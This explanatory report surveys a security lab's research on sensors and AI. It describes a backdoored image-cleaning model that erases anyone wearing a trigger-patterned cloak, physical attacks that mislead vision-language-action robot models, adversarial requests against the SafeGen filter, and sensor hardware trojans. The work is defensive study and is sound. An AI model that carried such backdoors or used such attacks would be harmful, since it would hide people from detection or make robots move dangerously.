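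A camera can also produce a false picture when its sensor is working correctly. Many newer cameras use an AI model to remove noise, rain or haze before anyone sees the picture. In *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, Zhu, Ji (the corresponding author) and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to erase anyone wearing a cloak with a certain repeated pattern and fill the gap with plausible background. This is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In 960 frames of real video, a leading object detector found the cloaked person 95% of the time without the backdoor and never with its most effective versions. In a separate test, 89 people spotted the cloaked person in 91.5% of ordinary images but only 26.8% of altered ones. The backdoor had little effect on the model's normal work, with average losses of less than 2% on three measures of image quality.

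The attacker would need to supply the model or tamper with its training data, so the study does not show that cameras already on sale have this flaw. The attack can also leave the person's shadow or reflection in the picture. Zhu and colleagues propose looking for these inconsistencies, since an existing tool for detecting filled-in areas did no better than chance. They also developed a test that searches a model for patterns that would trigger a backdoor. They say it detects all four versions of their attack, but their detailed results show that, in one of the two model designs, it could not recover the trigger for a variant that erases stop signs marked with a small patch.

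### Protecting faces and limiting image generators

The lab has also altered image processing to protect people's privacy. *CamPro* (2024), with Wenjun Zhu as first author and Ji as fifth of six, applies the same idea to cameras as MicPro, which hides a speaker's identity inside the microphone module. CamPro adjusts the camera's built-in colour and brightness processing so that the images are unsuitable for face recognition but software can still recognise what people are doing. It reduced the average accuracy of several face identification systems to 0.3%, and it resisted attackers who knew how it worked. It needs no extra hardware. The adjustments make the pictures look worse. CamPro includes a program to enhance them, but the researchers want to improve their appearance further.

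Xinfeng Li's SafeGen, on which Ji is sixth of seven authors, limits sexual content by changing the image generator instead of blocking certain requests, so rewording a request should not get round it. Developers of competing systems have reported weaknesses. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports that SafeGen removed between 58.58% and 92.31% of nudity in tests with requests designed to defeat such protections, although it still produced an image for every harmless request. *PromptSafe* (2025) reports that SafeGen often makes images vague or meaningless when it removes unsafe content.

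## Robot security: experiments and proposals for governance

Robots combine microphones, cameras and motion sensors with motors, so a false reading can lead to a dangerous movement. Ji spoke about this problem at a China Computer Federation meeting on the security of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot or vehicle. The meeting, part of the federation's Xiuhu series, brought together more than 20 specialists from universities and companies, and Xu was one of its two chairs. *具身智能安全* ("Embodied AI security") (陆, 黄 and colleagues, 2025) summarises the talks. 陆 is Xuancun Lu, who also led the lab's experiments on robots.

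According to this summary, Ji traced the danger to a mismatch between physical signals and the digital data that should represent them. This mismatch creates out-of-band vulnerabilities, in which hardware responds to signals it was not designed to handle. An attacker can aim sound, light or electromagnetic signals at a robot's sensors, motors or power supply while also exploiting weaknesses in its AI model. Ji said this could cause "mental hallucination", in which the robot perceives or decides wrongly, or "loss of bodily control", in which it moves abnormally or dangerously.

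### From a false reading to a system failure

*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea of a mismatch to classify attacks. "SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of survey that organises a field. Shilin Xiao is first author and Ji is corresponding author. The group wrote the paper for a security conference in February 2026.

They treat a sensor as a function that turns an intended signal x into an output y:

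y = f(x)

An out-of-range vulnerability involves the right kind of signal at the wrong strength or frequency. The sensor then follows a different rule, f′(x), which its designers did not intend. DolphinAttack is an example, because ultrasound is still sound. A cross-field vulnerability involves a different kind of signal, z. In the simplest case, its effect is added to the normal output:

y = f(x) + g(z)

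Poltergeist is an example of a cross-field effect, because sound affects a chip that should respond only to movement. Cross-field effects can also leak information, as when a camera's wiring gives off electromagnetic signals that reveal the picture.

The survey divides signals into seven kinds: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. An attack is possible if a chain of conversions can turn the attacker's signal into an electrical one inside the sensor. In the Light Commands attack on microphones, for example, light produces heat, heat produces movement and movement produces a voltage. Designers can use the scheme to look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Xiao and colleagues found no attacks that use heat, although many components are sensitive to temperature.

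They also compared how practical the known attacks are. Ultrasound has reached microphones from about 20 metres. Lasers work from further away, but usually need a fixed mount at long range. Electromagnetic interference sent through the air generally works only at short range, often within 10 cm, and tends to need expensive, bulky equipment. Interference sent along a cable can travel more than 10 metres, which supports Ji's view that the power supply is one way into a robot.

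A false reading does not always make a system fail. Many machines use feedback, comparing their measured state with the intended one and correcting the difference. A drone's flight control can ignore most disturbances that repeat more than five times a second. But feedback can also make things worse, because the machine will "correct" an error that does not exist. Errors can also build up. A robot can work out its heading by adding up a gyroscope's readings of how fast it is turning. If each reading is off by 1 degree per second and no other sensor corrects it, the heading will be off by 60 degrees after a minute.

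Extra sensors help only if the attacker cannot control the one the software relies on most. Xiao and colleagues cite an attack on a self-driving system that estimated its position using satellite navigation, lidar and motion sensors. When the lidar and motion readings were uncertain, the software relied mainly on the satellite signal, so a false signal could determine the position estimate. Extra sensors also give little protection against interference on a shared cable, because the interference can reach all of them.

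### Sensor attacks on robots that use AI models

*Phantom Menace*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, tested what happens when the affected machine is a robot run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026. Ji is ninth of its ten authors. The published version lists Ruochen Zhou, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, as corresponding author, but Ji's publication list gives Ji that role.

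The researchers tested four models: OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast. In a simulator, each model attempted four groups of tasks. One group varied the positions of the objects, another varied the objects, a third varied the goal, and the last required long sequences of actions. The researchers imitated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, using recordings of real attacks or descriptions from earlier papers. One microphone attack drowned out the instruction, and the other added a false instruction not to move.

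They then attacked a real robot arm that had to pick up a block and put it down. Each model made ten attempts under each attack. The table combines the results of all four models, using the strongest setting for the simulated camera attacks.

| Attack | Tasks completed in the simulator | Tasks completed by the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 33 of 40 |
| Laser blinding the camera | 40% | 0 of 40 |
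| Projected image | 77% | 2 of 40 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 61% | 3 of 40 |
| Coloured stripes from interference | 80% | 6 of 40 |
| Picture cut and wrongly joined | 55% | 0 of 40 |
| Blur caused by ultrasound | 43% | 1 of 40 |
| Instruction drowned out | 30% | 10 of 40 |
| False instruction added | 53% | 21 of 40 |

Lu and colleagues report a strong match between the simulated and physical results, which holds for the microphone attacks but not for the camera attacks. Across the six camera attacks, the models completed 59% of tasks in the simulator and only 5% on the real arm. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the tasks were different and the models learned the physical one from only an hour of recorded movements. Even so, success in the simulator is poor evidence that a robot would withstand the same attack in a factory.

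When the real arm failed, it dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong object or moved erratically. Dropped objects and collisions could injure someone, although the researchers tested only a block-moving task.

OpenVLA was the weakest model. It failed every simulated task under the strongest laser blinding and ultrasonic blur. The researchers attribute the other three models' better results partly to the use of several cameras. Long tasks were often harder to complete under attack. With the strongest laser stripes, for example, OpenVLA-OFT completed 95% of the tasks that varied object positions but 52% of the long ones.

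Some of the apparent resistance may come from memorisation. When the researchers removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98% of the tasks in the group with different objects, because each scene had only one matching instruction. In the group where the same scene could have several goals, it completed 10%. π0-fast was almost unaffected by the false instruction not to move. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0-fast and π0 may have memorised which actions go with which scenes. A robot that ignores a false command for this reason might also ignore a genuine command to stop.

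A later survey by other researchers, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), uses *Phantom Menace* as one of its examples and concludes that robots need to check the integrity of their physical surroundings. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) found that 29 of 58 recorded attacks began with sensors or their data. It recommends testing attacks on different robots and over long tasks, and measuring how quickly defences respond. By that standard, the physical evidence in *Phantom Menace* is narrow, because it comes from one type of arm and one task.

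Attackers can also target a robot without interfering with its sensors. POEX, another paper led by Xuancun Lu, is about harmful instructions that a robot's AI model turns into actions, and about ways to reduce the risk.

### Retraining the models

Lu and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds examples of attacks to a model's training data. About 30% of the added training data contained one of the six camera attacks, at varying strengths. With medium-strength attacks in the simulator, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from 28% to 51%. OpenVLA-OFT improved most against ultrasonic blur, from 68% to 97%. When there was no attack, the training lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about three percentage points and the other models' by less or not at all.

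Retraining helped more against some attacks than others. OpenVLA's success rate rose from almost zero to 44% under blur, but only from 42% to 45% under projected images. The reported results for the retrained models cover only medium-strength camera attacks in the simulator, and only the six types used in training. They therefore do not show whether retraining would have protected the real arm, or whether it helps against a new type of attack.

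Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) report in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* that training VLA models to be robust to changes in lighting can leave them "blind to color". That would matter for a robot that has to pick out a red block from blocks of other colors.

### Building protection into sensors

At the Xiuhu meeting, Ji argued that manufacturers should build security and privacy protection into sensors and other physical parts when they design them, instead of adding it later. Ji compared the first approach to "gene editing" before birth and the second to vaccination afterwards. The adversarial training in *Phantom Menace* is an example of the second approach.

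The best argument for Ji's view is that software receives the reading only after the attack has changed it. A filter or shield that blocks ultrasound can stop a hidden command whatever its wording, whereas a retrained model may recognise only attacks similar to those in its training data. Robot makers also have little information about which sensors are safe. Xiao and colleagues point out that manufacturers mainly test how accurately a sensor measures its intended signals. Tests for electromagnetic interference cover only some frequencies, and datasheets do not mention out-of-band vulnerabilities.

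Ji therefore also called for security standards, testing tools and test platforms, along with evaluation and protection throughout a robot's life. These would help even if the gene-editing comparison is too optimistic. A manufacturer has little reason to pay for a safer microphone if customers cannot tell it from an ordinary one, and a standard test would let customers compare products.

The same reasoning applies to privacy. Ji's publication list includes a two-page comment on sensor-based privacy protection in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering* (2024), with Ji as first author. The lab's MicPro and CamPro apply this idea to voices and faces. Xiao and colleagues suggest going further and encrypting readings inside the sensor. The encryption could be based on small manufacturing differences between the light-detecting parts of an image sensor. They found few existing defences against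 attackers who try to read a sensor's data.

### Cost, existing devices and unforeseen attacks

Ji's joint papers give reasons why gene editing cannot be enough. Xiao and colleagues write that designers cannot practically remove every imperfection, because some come from the materials and circuits themselves. They conclude that changing a sensor's circuits cannot fully remove the problem and that the wider system also needs defences. This position is more moderate than the slogan, but the two are compatible if Ji meant only that manufacturers should start with design.

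Cost is one obstacle to protecting sensors. More sensitive sensors are useful in low-power devices because they detect weaker signals, but weaker interference can also disturb them. Shielding adds size and expense, and a stronger filter may remove part of the wanted signal. A spare sensor can require a new circuit board and control software. As a cheaper alternative for accelerometers, Xiao and colleagues propose putting several moving parts in one chip, each resonating at a different frequency, so that a single tone is unlikely to disturb them all.

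In *关键信息基础设施物联网安全发展态势及展望* ("Internet of Things Security in Critical Information Infrastructure"), 徐 (Wenyuan Xu), 程 and colleagues (2026) similarly concede that function and cost often prevent designers from removing a flaw at its root. Ji is the last of the four authors. In such cases they recommend monitoring for abnormal signals, making a sensor's behaviour harder to predict, and reducing the number of ways an attacker can get in. They also describe research on protection against out-of-band attacks as early-stage, with mostly small-scale results that are not ready for practical use.

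Design changes also don't help devices already sold. A robot may stay in service for years, and replacing its sensors could cost more than the owner is willing to pay. For old sensors that manufacturers cannot redesign, Xiao and colleagues ask only that the datasheet disclose the weakness. A software defense is then the realistic choice, because an update can deliver it to existing robots, as one could deliver NormDetect to voice assistants. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes a defense for robots that combines the camera image with the robot's information about its own body. Its tests mainly involved misleading images placed in the camera's view. Protecting the sensor would not help against those, because even a perfectly designed camera would record them faithfully.

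Unforeseen attacks are a problem for both approaches. Designers can block a whole class of signals, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but only once they know the sensor responds to that class. Microphone makers had no obvious reason to worry about lasers before Light Commands. The survey's grid of conversions could help designers find such weaknesses earlier, but they would still have to decide which ones are worth the expense of fixing.

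Someone could also tamper with the design itself. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; Ji is seventh of eight authors) studies hidden circuits that an attacker in the supply chain adds to a sensor. The circuits stay inactive until they receive a particular physical signal, and can then falsify the sensor's readings or disable it. In tests on 14 sensors, the signal activated the circuits more than 95% of the time on average, and the sensors' normal behaviour stayed over 97% similar to that of an unaltered sensor. The attack can work on sensors that resist known forms of signal injection. Protection at the design stage therefore depends on trusting everyone who designs, makes, assembles and repairs the part.

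### Proposals for governance

In 2025, Xu, Ji and colleagues published an article on the governance of embodied AI in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, with Ji as corresponding author. They consider risks in the information, physical and social domains, and divide security into that of the robot itself, its interactions and its applications. They propose principles and practical measures for governance.

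Xu and colleagues use the same division in their 2026 article. Security of the robot itself concerns its models, sensors, motors and data, including threats from false signals and poisoned training data. Security of interaction concerns what happens when the robot is around people, objects and other machines. For example, a robot that fails to recognise a person may injure them. At the level of applications, the dangers are malicious code in the information domain, interference or hijacking in the physical domain, and ethical disputes and unclear responsibility in the social domain.

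Beyond sensor design, their measures include common terms and technical requirements, different rules for different levels of risk, and test platforms that combine simulation with real hardware. Developers would register their models and hardware with the authorities, and robots would keep "black box" records, like those on aircraft, to help investigators establish who was responsible for an accident. The article describes many of these measures as already in place but also calls for dedicated rules on embodied AI, so it is unclear what manufacturers are currently required to do.

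The lab's own research implies a weakness in the black box. If it records only the digital readings, then after an attack on a sensor it will show that the robot responded correctly to an obstacle or command that never existed. Investigators would also need evidence of the physical signal, perhaps from an extra sensor that detects interference. Otherwise they might blame the AI model or the user for an attack on the hardware.

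### Other views at the Xiuhu meeting

Ji concentrated on attackers who deceive a robot or disrupt its hardware. Yaodong Yang of Peking University took a broader view and distinguished two kinds of safety, one that comes from within the model and one that protects against outside disturbances. The first means that a robot follows human values in its decisions without prompting. The second includes protection against deliberate attacks and unfamiliar situations, so it overlaps with Ji's concerns. Yang also said that robots must learn to respect physical laws and feedback as well as human preferences.

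The two approaches deal with different failures, so a company that tests only a robot's sensors or only its values could still sell one that is dangerous. The robot could have accurate sensors and still carry out a harmful goal, or it could have good values but fail to detect the person in front of it.

Chen Tian of Nanjing University warned that humans may cease to be the only dominant intelligence on Earth, and cited the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on mass unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth and possible threats to human survival. Tian wanted research to go beyond the technical security of individual systems and consider the future of society as a whole. Ji's proposals would do little about these dangers, but they are far easier to test because a laboratory can measure, for example, whether a sensor resists ultrasound.

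The participants jointly concluded that robots need robust algorithms and well-protected sensors and motors, and that alignment with human values is a key part of security. They also called for standards and test platforms, as Ji had, and for clearer laws on who is responsible when a robot causes harm.

Other parts of the joint statement do not appear in the summary of Ji's talk. The participants called embodied AI the most likely route to artificial general intelligence. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes this view as influential in China. The participants also urged China to produce its own key robot hardware and software. This could reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but an insider at a domestic company could still carry out the kind of tampering described in *SenTrojan*.
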